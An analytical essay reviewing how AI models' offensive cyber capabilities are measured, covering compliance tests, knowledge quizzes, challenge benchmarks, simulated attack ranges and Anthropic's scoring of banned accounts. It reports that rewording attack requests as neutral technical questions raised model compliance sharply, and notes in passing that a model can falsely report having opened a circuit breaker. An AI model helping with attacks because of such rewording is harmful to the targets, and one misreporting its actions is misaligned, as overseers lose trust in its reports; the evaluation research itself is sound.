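In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page still listed Gemini 3 Pro's as the only full safety report. That month, Google DeepMind (2026) presented 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cheaper model for security work, with results from CyberGym and from a test of finding critical, well-hidden flaws by Google's Big Sleep team. For Gemini 4, Google DeepMind listed these scores on its product page in mid-November 2026:

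| Benchmark | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-bench | 71.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| ExploitGym | 54.8% | 42.0% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 88.2% | 83.4% | 85.4% |

These benchmarks concentrate on software flaws. They test something that matters to attackers, since preparing the means of attack took the largest average share of the cost in the 2025 survey, but they give little information about reconnaissance, evasion or what a model can do inside a network. The product page is meant to attract customers, so it is poor evidence of whether Google has stopped using stages and bottlenecks in its safety tests. It also gives no result for the 13 simulated attacks that Gemini 3 Pro could not complete.

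## Tests of AI models built from ATT&amp;CK techniques

Google DeepMind started from the stages of an attack and looked for challenges to match them. Other evaluators have started from ATT&CK and turned its entries into test items. They have to invent part of each item, because an entry describes something attackers do rather than a task with a right answer.

Take Credentials from Password Stores (T1555), the entry for what the attacker did on the accountant's computer. An evaluator could turn it into at least four quite different items:

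| What the evaluator measures | Invented item for T1555 | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | A request for a program that steals passwords from a browser | Whether the model refuses |
| Knowledge | A multiple-choice question about where a browser keeps its passwords | Whether the model picks the right option |
| Performance | A computer with a password saved in its browser | Whether the model finds the password |
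| Assistance | A question about a faulty script that reads the browser's password file | Whether the model's answer fixes the script |

A model might refuse the first request, answer the question correctly, fail to find the password but repair the script, and all four results would have the same ATT&CK number.

### Compliance: Meta's CyberSecEval

CyberSecEval, a family of tests that Meta first released in 2023, includes requests for help with attacks drawn from ATT&CK categories. For the second version, released in April 2024, people wrote short descriptions of what an attacker wants, and a Llama model expanded them into instructions to write working code (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, 2025). For the third version, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues sent attack requests one at a time and did not try to talk a model out of a refusal (*CYBERSECEVAL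 3*, 2024). They found that models generally refused the most serious requests and that Meta's content filter, Llama Guard 3, improved protection.

Whether a model agrees to help is weak evidence of its ability, since it may refuse a task it could do, or agree to one and write a program that doesn't work.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of the network equipment company Cisco, provide the clearest evidence for this. They gave three models 40 blunt requests from HarmBench, a general test of harmful requests, and 100 from CyberSecEval 2. They also wrote 100 requests of their own in two forms, one that reveals the attacker's intent and one that reads like an ordinary technical question.

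| Model | Complied: HarmBench | Complied: CyberSecEval 2 | Complied: intent revealed | Complied: neutral wording | Correct: neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 50% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 45% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 60% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

GPT-4 complied with 13% of the requests in one set and 99% in another, although its skills were the same. The sets contain different requests, so wording explains only part of the gap. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own requests came in two forms with the same purpose, and compliance still differed by 31 percentage points between them. Of the three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro complied most often on the first three sets and gave the fewest correct answers.

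Wan and colleagues at Meta separated a model's willingness from its ability. To test how well Llama 3 could deceive a simulated phishing victim, they used a "helpful-only" version of the model, so that safety training would not hide what it could do. Human graders gave Llama 3 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasion and GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. In another test, the Llama model had to carry out the phases of a ransomware attack on a Windows machine, but it failed to exploit the machine effectively or keep its access. Krishna and colleagues at Amazon similarly treat a model's security knowledge and its willingness to use that knowledge for attacks as separate questions.

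Compliance is still worth measuring when people can reach a model only through its developer's service, because a refusal there can stop an attacker from getting help. It matters much less for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and whose safeguards are easier to get around.

### Knowledge and reasoning: MITRE's OCCULT

In *OCCULT*, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) present MITRE's own framework for testing AI models, which lets security experts build repeatable tests. They wanted to move away from all-or-nothing puzzles such as CTF challenges and relate results to threats that defenders recognise. They tried it out with three tests, which measure such different things that an overall score would mean very little.

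The Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL) is the part most closely tied to ATT&CK. A specialist in simulated attacks wrote multiple-choice questions around a scenario, and software changes details such as network addresses and usernames so that a model cannot memorise the answers. *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, the 2024 conference slides by Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, reports that models answered 70% of the first scenario's questions correctly on average. They did well on questions about some techniques, such as scheduled tasks, and badly on others, such as guessing passwords by brute force.

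By February 2025, the top scores left little room for improvement. According to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered all 30 questions in the scenario and 91.8% of a longer set of 183. GPT-4o scored 85.2% on the longer set but took 8 seconds, compared with 31 minutes for DeepSeek-R1. Models still averaged under 50% on Kerberoasting and on password spraying (trying a common password on many accounts).

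The 30 questions cover 44 techniques, so some questions must cover more than one. A correct answer to one of these counts towards several techniques, even if the model needed to understand only one. Changing the usernames prevents a model from memorising a particular question, but the model may still have read a description of the technique. SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats* quotes the MITRE team as writing that "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient".

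**Network relationships.** The second test uses BloodHound, a program that maps who has access to what in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers in a company network. Attackers use these maps to find a route from an ordinary account to an administrator's. The researchers generated artificial networks and ran 12 of BloodHound's standard queries on them. They gave each model the network data and a plain description of each query, and counted how many of BloodHound's results the model also found.

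Llama 3.1 405B found 52.5% of the high-value targets, according to Cyber Security News, but scored only 35% on a query for the most privileged users open to Kerberoasting. Each query involved about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the test depends heavily on careful reading of long inputs. It is a fairly good test of reasoning but a poor guide to danger, because an attacker can run BloodHound instead.

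In the third test, a model carries out a simulated operation inside CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of a computer network, which offers more than 60 actions based on real tools. In the scenario with published results, the model must move from one machine to another. The 2024 slides describe 15 runs per model without guidance, scored by the number of actions used.

Cyber Security News reports that Llama 3.1 70B reached the goal in 8 steps and left 32 traces, while Cohere's Command R+ took 34 steps and left 200. All the models set off three to five times as many alerts as human operators. Both models would have received the same score on a test that recorded only success, although Command R+ would have been far easier to catch. The scenario covers only a small part of an attack, and because CyberLayer is a simulation, the results depend on how closely it matches a real network.

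These models are now old. In August 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* reported that the OCCULT team planned to test more models and build fuller operational scenarios. Newer models cannot exceed DeepSeek-R1's perfect score in the 30-question scenario, but they could differ in how many steps they need and how much noise they make.

### Performance: the 3CB benchmark

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (Anurin et al., 2024) tests 14 models on 15 practical challenges based on ATT&CK techniques. Anurin and colleagues wanted the challenges to represent all the skills relevant to cyberattacks, and wrote new ones so that models could not have seen the solutions in training.

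For example, the evaluators based the "sshhijack" challenge on Remote Service Session Hijacking (T1563), in which an attacker takes over a connection that somebody else has already opened. They set up a small network of isolated containers, one of which has an open connection to a second machine over SSH, a common way to log in to a remote computer. The model gets a command line and has to use the existing connection to read the flag, which is in a file on the second machine. In the invoice intrusion, the equivalent would be finding the accountant already connected to the file server, so that the attacker needed no password.

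A model that finds the flag has certainly done this once. But ATT&CK also lists hijacking Windows Remote Desktop sessions under T1563, which the challenge does not test.

Some of the challenges leave out the hardest part of the technique. In "spearphish", the model has to set up a server and send a link, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the target is known to open every link it receives by email.

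Anurin and colleagues used ATT&CK version 15.1, which had 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques. Their fifteen challenges represent at most 2.4% of those 637 entries.

Even the number of tactics covered is uncertain. Anurin and colleagues claim to cover all 14, but their table of challenges lists only 13 and omits Resource Development. The table puts the "sign" challenge, in which the model has to create a key and sign a program with it, under Defense Evasion. Elsewhere the paper labels the same challenge T1587, which is a Resource Development technique. The benchmark therefore covers 13 tactics by the first label and 14 by the second, even though the evaluators chose the techniques themselves before testing any model.

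Anurin and colleagues deliberately scored the models generously. They ran each model at least ten times with each set-up they tried and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, reasoning that a determined attacker might find an even better set-up. They ran some combinations of model and challenge 10 times and others up to 228, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The same is true of Google's tests of successive Gemini models.

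Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best overall, but no model did well on everything. GPT-4o solved one of the hardest challenges, which required it to find a vulnerable service and run its own commands there. Small changes to the set-up also affected results. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it wrote its commands in XML than in JSON, two common formats for structured text.

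A model's willingness also affects its score, because 3CB counts a refusal as a failure. OpenAI's o1 models did poorly largely because of their safety filters. Refusals can be hard to recognise, because Anurin and colleagues noticed that models often apologised for being unable to do the task instead of saying they were unwilling.

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey from June, still lists GPT-4o's 73% success rate as the best result on 3CB. Newer models may do better, but the survey records no higher score. Eleven of the challenges have been public since 2024, so a newer model might have seen them in training. The four unpublished ones, which include "sshhijack", would be a fairer test.

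### Assistance: Lukošiūtė and Swanda's 100 prompts

Lukošiūtė and Swanda thought existing tests missed the most ordinary kind of misuse, in which a person runs the attack and asks a chatbot for help with small problems. In their prompts, the user therefore mentions specific tools and operating systems and asks for one thing at a time. In one, the user asks why a piece of code isn't saving to a file, without mentioning that the code smuggles a malicious file past a company's defences.

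Lukošiūtė and Swanda graded some answers by looking for expected words and others by running the model's script in an isolated container. They ran every prompt five times. The correct-answer rates in the table above come from this test. They compare these rates to the models' usefulness as programming assistants at the time, which seems fair for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.

They say the prompts cover eight tactics, but their table also includes 16 prompts for a ninth, Privilege Escalation. No prompts cover Initial Access, Lateral Movement or Resource Development. They chose techniques for which they could write a detailed question and check the answer automatically, and breaking in usually depends too much on the particular target for that. This is a sensible way to get reliable scores, but it favours the parts of an attack that fit in a single question.

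#### From a score to a risk

The paper mainly argues that such scores measure only part of the risk. Engineers who assess risk normally identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur, and estimate its consequences. A benchmark covers the first step and part of the second, since attackers are more likely to use a model that works. It doesn't show whether they will use it or how much harm would follow.

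Lukošiūtė and Swanda propose four questions about use: whether the model cuts attackers' costs, lets them attack many more targets, requires little expertise, and helps them get past defences. Three more concern harm: which attackers would use the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as a cautionary example. Models had been able to write good phishing emails for some time, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023. An industry group's count of attacks rose until March 2023 and then fell sharply, a drop the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what limited phishing, though they concede that attackers may have been slow to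 adopt the new tools. The number of reported attacks also doesn't show whether each email had become more convincing.

They judged the risk from chatbot assistance to be moderate. The assistance sped up known techniques, but attackers still needed technical knowledge to use it, and it didn't let them attack on a much larger scale.

This seems right about the gap between capability and risk. A model that answers half of these questions correctly could matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on who asks them. But "moderate" is a judgement rather than a measurement. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's conclusion depends on whether novices could use the answers, which they did not test. They also discuss the objection that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. They reply that researchers still have to set priorities, which is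 true, but an evaluator can test broadly first and then study the abilities that look most worrying.

The judgement is also out of date, because tools now automate more of the work, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned would raise the risk. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can write and run scripts on demand. RAND adds that some non-technical users may still struggle to install it, but that this obstacle is shrinking quickly, partly because chatbots can help. An attacker who no longer has to ask the right question, copy the answer and fix the errors needs much less of the knowledge that Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected to be a barrier.

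### Industrial systems: CritBench

Nearly all of these tests concern ordinary office computers and servers. But *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks in digital substations, the parts of an electricity grid where equipment changes voltages and switches lines on and off. In 30 tasks the model reads configuration files, in 30 it analyses recorded network traffic, and in 21 it interacts with a running simulation of a substation device, for instance to open a circuit breaker.

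For the live tasks, the evaluators check the state of the device instead of relying on the model's output. This is a good rule because a model can easily report that it opened a breaker that is still closed.

GPT-5.1 had the highest overall success rate, 86.4%, and GPT-5 nano the lowest, 43.3%. On the live tasks, results depended heavily on whether the model had CritLayer, a set of tools for the protocols that substations use:

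| Model | Live tasks without CritLayer | Live tasks with CritLayer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |

Qwen3.5 came last without the tools and third with them, so an evaluator who tested only without the tools might have wrongly concluded that it knew little about substations. Keppler and colleagues also write that models did badly on the most harmful tasks, such as disabling a protection relay. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's 98.1%, unless the failures came mostly from weaker models or from runs without the tools.

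CritBench only partly counts as an ATT&CK-based test. Its tasks come from the technical standard for substations, and Keppler and colleagues map them to eight techniques in ATT&CK for industrial control systems to put their coverage in context. Some of the matches are loose. For example, they map checking configuration files for unauthorised changes to Project File Infection, although the task doesn't involve infecting a file. The current industrial matrix has 78 techniques, so CritBench leaves most of them untested.

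### Does one success show command of a technique?

The tests that measure ability differ greatly in how much each item has to represent:

| Test | Items | What they cover | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACTL, first scenario | 30 questions | 44 techniques | The right option |
| 3CB | 15 challenges | At most 15 of 637 techniques and sub-techniques | The flag, in any attempt |
| Lukošiūtė and Swanda | 100 prompts | Nine tactics | Expected words or a working script |
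| CritBench | 81 tasks | Eight industrial techniques | The right answer or the right change to the device |

A test can require very little evidence of ability. Splunk's *Autonomous Adversaries* used Lukošiūtė and Swanda's test to compare what models can explain with what attackers commonly do. For Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105), which means bringing tools into a compromised network, the paper reports that the test checks the answer for common file-transfer methods, such as the programs wget and curl. Many people who know those names could not get a hacking tool past a company's defences.

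If attackers have ten ways of carrying out a technique and a model can manage three of them, an evaluator who tests one at random will pass the model 30% of the time and credit it with the whole technique. Testing three different ways at random and requiring success on all of them cuts the pass rate to less than 1%. Several varied items per technique would be much more informative than one, and CritBench's ratio of about ten tasks per technique is closer to what is needed. But ATT&CK techniques vary in breadth, and the broader ones need more items.

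A single success, such as hijacking an SSH session, still shows that a model can do the task, and 3CB's rule of counting any success suits this limited claim well. However, the total number of successes does not measure the share of ATT&CK that a model has mastered. A failure proves less than a success, because the model might succeed with a different format or better tools.

Technique-level tests are most relevant when a person supplies the plan, because it then matters a good deal whether the model can do small, separate tasks reliably. One example is LameHug, malware that Ukraine's national response team linked to APT28 in July 2025. It contained plain-language descriptions of tasks and sent them to an open-weight model, which turned them into commands for the malware to run. Gianpaolo Russo of the OCCULT team told Infosecurity Magazine that the human operators had scripted all the control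 and left only low-level work to the model.

These tests leave out orchestration when the model also has to plan. Irregular thinks existing benchmarks are gradually becoming too easy for the best models and miss how each step of a real campaign depends on others. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a move from isolated tasks to cyber ranges. Google's published scores for Gemini 4 come from tests built on software flaws, not ATT&CK techniques.

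The consultancy Booz Allen now scores models by what they do inside a network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports a score of 80 for Claude Mythos, which took over the network even without a stolen login, and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13, placing 15th of 18 models, but that ranking no longer held once Booz Allen paired it with the software mentioned in the title.

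## Measuring how many steps of a simulated attack a model completes

Evaluators can use a cyber range to turn a stage model into a score. They build a network, divide an attack on it into steps, and record how many steps an AI model completes. The AI model has to link the steps itself, unlike in a challenge built around a single technique, and an attempt that fails partway still provides some information. But completing 16 of 32 steps may amount to much more or much less than half the attack.

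### The Last Ones

The best-known example is "The Last Ones", a range from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts build such ranges by arranging machines, services and vulnerabilities into a chain that the attacker works through in order. The chain in "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. AISI's chart of the results also marks nine milestones, which run from initial reconnaissance (M1) to full network takeover (M9), according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

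The chain begins once the attacker has access to the network. In the invoice intrusion, that would be after the accountant had opened the file. The test would not cover finding the flaw, writing the exploit or sending the email, so a model could complete all 32 steps without showing that it can get into a company's network.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for the whole attack, or about 37 minutes per step on average. For over a third of its shorter tasks, AISI instead timed real experts.

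In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a model's score is the share of the 32 steps it completes within 100 million tokens. During the attempt, the model learns only whether it has finished the whole task, not whether it has completed a step. This is realistic, since an intruder on a real network gets no such signal either.

The defences are much less realistic. The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off alerts. A step therefore counts the same whether the model completed it quietly or after hundreds of failed logins.

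### Results from April to July 2026

| Date | Model | Average steps completed | Attempts that completed all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| July | GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
| July | Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
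| July | Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

AISI reported the April results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and the May results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The July results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese open-weight models.

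Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Most of that gap comes from the three attempts in which Mythos Preview completed every step. Those three account for 96 of its 220 total steps, so its other seven attempts averaged only about 18.

Ten attempts are also too few to measure a completion rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 completions would still occur about 37% of the time. The results on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence that the newer version improved. It completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version never completed it.

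The score also depends on how much computation the evaluators allow. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they tested on The Last Ones were still making progress at the 100-million-token limit. They recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. AISI estimates that a run to the limit costs about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could afford to run it many times.

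By July, four publicly released closed-weight models and Kimi K3 had completed the range at least once. AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attack. Its chance of completing the attack is then the product of its chances at each step, as it was for the seven stages of the Kill Chain.

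| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95³² = 19% | 15.3 |
| 97% | 0.97³² = 38% | 20.1 |
| 99% | 0.99³² = 72% | 27.2 |

A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time fails to complete the whole attack in four out of five attempts. Under these assumptions, a model that completes the range in 30% of attempts succeeds at 96.3% of steps, and one that completes it in 60% succeeds at 98.4%. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore double the number of completed attacks, so a doubling like the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview doesn't require a new skill.

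The real results fit this arithmetic only loosely. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, which implies a success rate of about 97.6% per step. At that rate, it would be expected to complete 46% of attempts, but it completed 30%. With ten attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance, though there are other good reasons to doubt the assumptions.

One reason is that a failed step does not always end the attack. If the model can try each step twice, and the second try is independent of the first, a 95% success rate per step becomes 99.75%, and the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 19% to 92%. Having another route to the same machine helps in a similar way. A route of four steps at 95% each works 81% of the time, and adding a second, equally good route raises the chance of reaching the machine to 97%.

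Repeated attempts at a step are rarely independent. A model will probably correct a mistyped command on its next try, but it may keep failing in the same way if it doesn't understand how a service checks passwords. In that case, the outcome depends less on the model's average reliability than on whether the attack contains a step it cannot do at all.

A failed try also matters less in The Last Ones than in a real attack, because the model only uses more tokens to try again. If each failed first try gave defenders a 20% chance of noticing and removing the attacker before the second, the chance of completing all 32 steps would fall from 92% to 68%. The 20% is invented, but the example shows how much a model's score could drop if defenders were watching.

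### Is a step a unit?

*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 19 papers on using language models for attacks, published between 2023 and May 2025. Happe was the lead author of three of them. The papers describe 18 prototypes, and all report whether each task succeeded. Only six also track intermediate steps, and they share no common vocabulary or definition of a sub-task. In one, human security testers matched the logs to ATT&CK. Another sorted the work into ten broad categories from a US government testing guide. Others listed the required steps in advance.

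Whoever designs a range therefore has a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as a step. In the invoice intrusion, one evaluator might count three steps after entry: taking the passwords, logging in to the file server and copying the records. Another might split the first step into finding the browser's password file, copying it, obtaining the key and decrypting the contents, which makes six steps in all. A model that gets the passwords but can't log in to the server scores 33% with the first evaluator and 67% with the second.

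Steps also differ in difficulty. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but it stalled there while stronger models went further. Going from 11 steps to 15 is evidently harder than going from 7 to 11.

The same steps can be harder in a larger network. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a benchmark of 287 attack chains, each set in four versions of a network. Between the smallest and the largest version, the share of attacks that four models completed fell by about 10 percentage points, and the median number of tool calls rose by 51% to 74%. The chain stayed the same length in each version, so the added difficulty came from having more to search through.

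A more serious problem is that a model stuck at an early step cannot show what it can do at later ones. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network. AISI rightly said that this did not show the model was bad at industrial attacks, which it never got to attempt. AISI is similarly careful about GLM-5.2, because a stall could mean that the model lacks the security skill for one step or that it cannot sustain a long plan.

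Evaluators can partly solve this by starting some attempts further along the chain, with the access the model would have gained by then. They can also vary what they tell the model. In *RangeFactory*, all four models did much better when told which services to attack and which published flaws those services had. This suggests finding a way in was a large part of the difficulty, which a step count alone would not show.

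Helping the model can distort its score, though. Happe and Cito describe an optional mode in CyBench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model answers a series of questions, such as which files contain the login details. Each correct answer counts as progress. But the model also learns from the questions what to look for next, so the score reflects how well it performs with guidance.

Happe and Cito's broader objection is that counting steps assumes an attack follows a single sequence. Real attacks branch, run in parallel and return to earlier steps, which is why security professionals often draw them as trees or graphs. The Cyber Kill Chain's fixed order has long drawn the same criticism. In GOAD, a practice network with dozens of possible routes, nobody has documented all of them, so evaluators could only count how many machines and accounts a model had taken over.

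Checking against a list of expected commands is especially prone to error. If the list requires the tool *cme* and the model uses its newer replacement, *nxc*, the checker may record a failure. Happe and Cito therefore recommend defining each sub-task by its result, such as obtaining a working login, and stating what must be true before the sub-task can begin. The evaluator still has to choose the results, but the model can reach them in its own way.

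The step count is most useful for roughly ranking models. On the same attack chain, with the same budget, a model that regularly reaches step 22 has done more than one that regularly stops at step 16. This doesn't mean it has done 37.5% more, and its 22 steps can't be compared with 22 steps in another range.

Models do not always rank the same on ranges as they do on tests of separate skills. On AISI's shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, but on the range The Last Ones it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. This is some evidence that ranges test abilities the shorter tasks don't, such as keeping track of a long operation. AISI gives the range comparison less weight because it has few ranges and many short tasks.

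### Two companies' own measures

Irregular's own measure, CyScenarioBench, uses attack trees instead of a single chain. Each tree shows the routes an attacker could take and what each move requires. Irregular builds the trees from real incidents and sets them in new, private environments.

Irregular evaluates models at three levels, on a single task, on one branch of a tree, and on a whole campaign with several possible routes. Comparing the levels could show whether a model fails because it lacks a skill or because it can't combine the skills it has. The evaluators also record how attempts fail, such as whether the model chose a bad branch, lost track of the network's state, or couldn't recover from its own mistake.

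Some scenarios include simulated employees who vary in how suspicious they are, meeting recordings in which someone mentions a password, and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. These cover parts of the invoice intrusion that The Last Ones leaves out. But outsiders cannot inspect the scenarios, and Irregular's description of the benchmark includes no model scores. Irregular acknowledges that its tools for measuring how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse.

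The Kill Chain Attainment Score, Booz Allen's own measure, is closer to a traditional stage model. It has seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and objective. All but the first and last resemble ATT&CK's tactics more than the stages of the original Kill Chain. The objective is usually administrative control of the network.

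Each model controls a real attacking machine without extra scaffolding and repeats the attack both with and without a stolen login. The Last Ones does not distinguish between these two situations. Booz Allen sensibly verifies what happened using network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors rather than relying on the model's account.

In the update of 28 October 2026, the highest score for a US model was 86. The Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash scored 70, compared with a previous Chinese high of 47. Booz Allen reports that Claude Opus 5 gained full administrative control in every attempt in both scenarios. If the score measured only the furthest stage reached, Opus 5 should have scored 100, so something else must affect it. It is hard to tell what a 16-point gap between two models means, because Booz Allen's explanation of the method doesn't include the points for each stage or the other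 factors that count.

Refusals make the ranking harder to interpret, as they did in 3CB. Booz Allen marks the models that would not attack without special authorisation from their developers, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8. These models' results reflect the access Booz Allen had as well as what the models can do.

### Adding defenders and removing the planned route

A few evaluators have begun to add defenders to their ranges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports attacks by Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated company network of 13 machines, with and without another AI agent defending it.

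| Condition | Time | Machines fully controlled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defender, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 | Partial success |
| No defender, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 | Network conquered |
| Opus 4.6 defending | 12 h 9 min | 6 | Network conquered |

The defended attack took almost three times as long as the second undefended one, and the attacker controlled about half as many machines. But the two undefended sessions differed just as much in the number of machines, so there are too few sessions to show how much the defender helped. They do show the weakness of partial scores, since the attacker controlled six machines in two of the sessions but conquered the network in only one of those two.

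AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) presents a harder range that lacks the other main feature of the earlier one, a planned route for the attacker to find. The model has to obtain the stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password, which would give it control of the research part of a fictional company. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short by a technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

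The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. It gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, presumably for its fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives that model's median time as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models devised and tested new techniques, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

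Zero Energy has no fixed chain of steps to count, so its results don't depend on which steps the author chose. However, a pass or fail doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been one obstacle away from the password or nowhere near it, and its completion rate would be the same. Two models with perfect records can be distinguished only by time and cost.

The range has stronger defences than The Last Ones, including automated protection on the machines, but still no people or AI agents respond to the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautions that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords because it didn't work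 well in the simulation.

A misconfigured router also made the attack easier. It let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines on its edge. They still had no login, and what they did from there remains impressive, but the result doesn't show that they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to fix the fault and run the next version from starting positions both outside and inside the network.

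## Anthropic's mapping of banned accounts onto ATT&amp;CK

A cyber range shows what an AI model can do in a network that evaluators have built, while records of misuse show what attackers ask a model to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic, uses ATT&CK to classify such records from 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

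### From accounts to technique numbers

Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators identified the accounts. For each one, the team summarized the activity, picked out the techniques described in the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 entries and all 14 tactics in that version.

That is an average of 16.7 observations per account, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. Because these numbers are close, an observation probably means a technique appeared in an account's summary, not a single use of it. Someone who asked for one phishing email may therefore look the same as someone who asked for thousands. An observation also doesn't show that the technique worked.

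The researchers chose the 832 accounts because the records had enough detail to identify the techniques, so they are not a random sample of the accounts Anthropic banned. This selection probably favours attackers who did a lot with Claude or were investigated closely. Guru and colleagues also don't report checking how often independent coders would choose the same techniques.

### Adding up risk

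The researchers gave every account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It has three components:

| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the attacker's intent is, how skilled they are, what threat intelligence shows about them, and how they try to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
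| Impact | 0–30 | The actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

The "Vulnerability" score gives the most points for programmatic access and for tools such as Claude Code, because these let an attacker automate actions. It does not measure software flaws. Claude itself grades the attacker's skill from their prompts and use of tools.

Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues explain that this makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, but they wanted to know which accounts deserve attention. Two invented accounts show the difference. The last column expresses each component as a share of its maximum, multiplies the shares together, and puts the product on a 100-point scale.

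| Invented account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds working malware; no known victim | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Runs a clumsy fraud with a few victims | 15 | 15 | 12 | 42 | 7 |

Multiplication ranks the malware author last, even though Anthropic would want to catch this person before the malware reaches a victim. Addition also accounts for cases without malicious intent, such as an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit.

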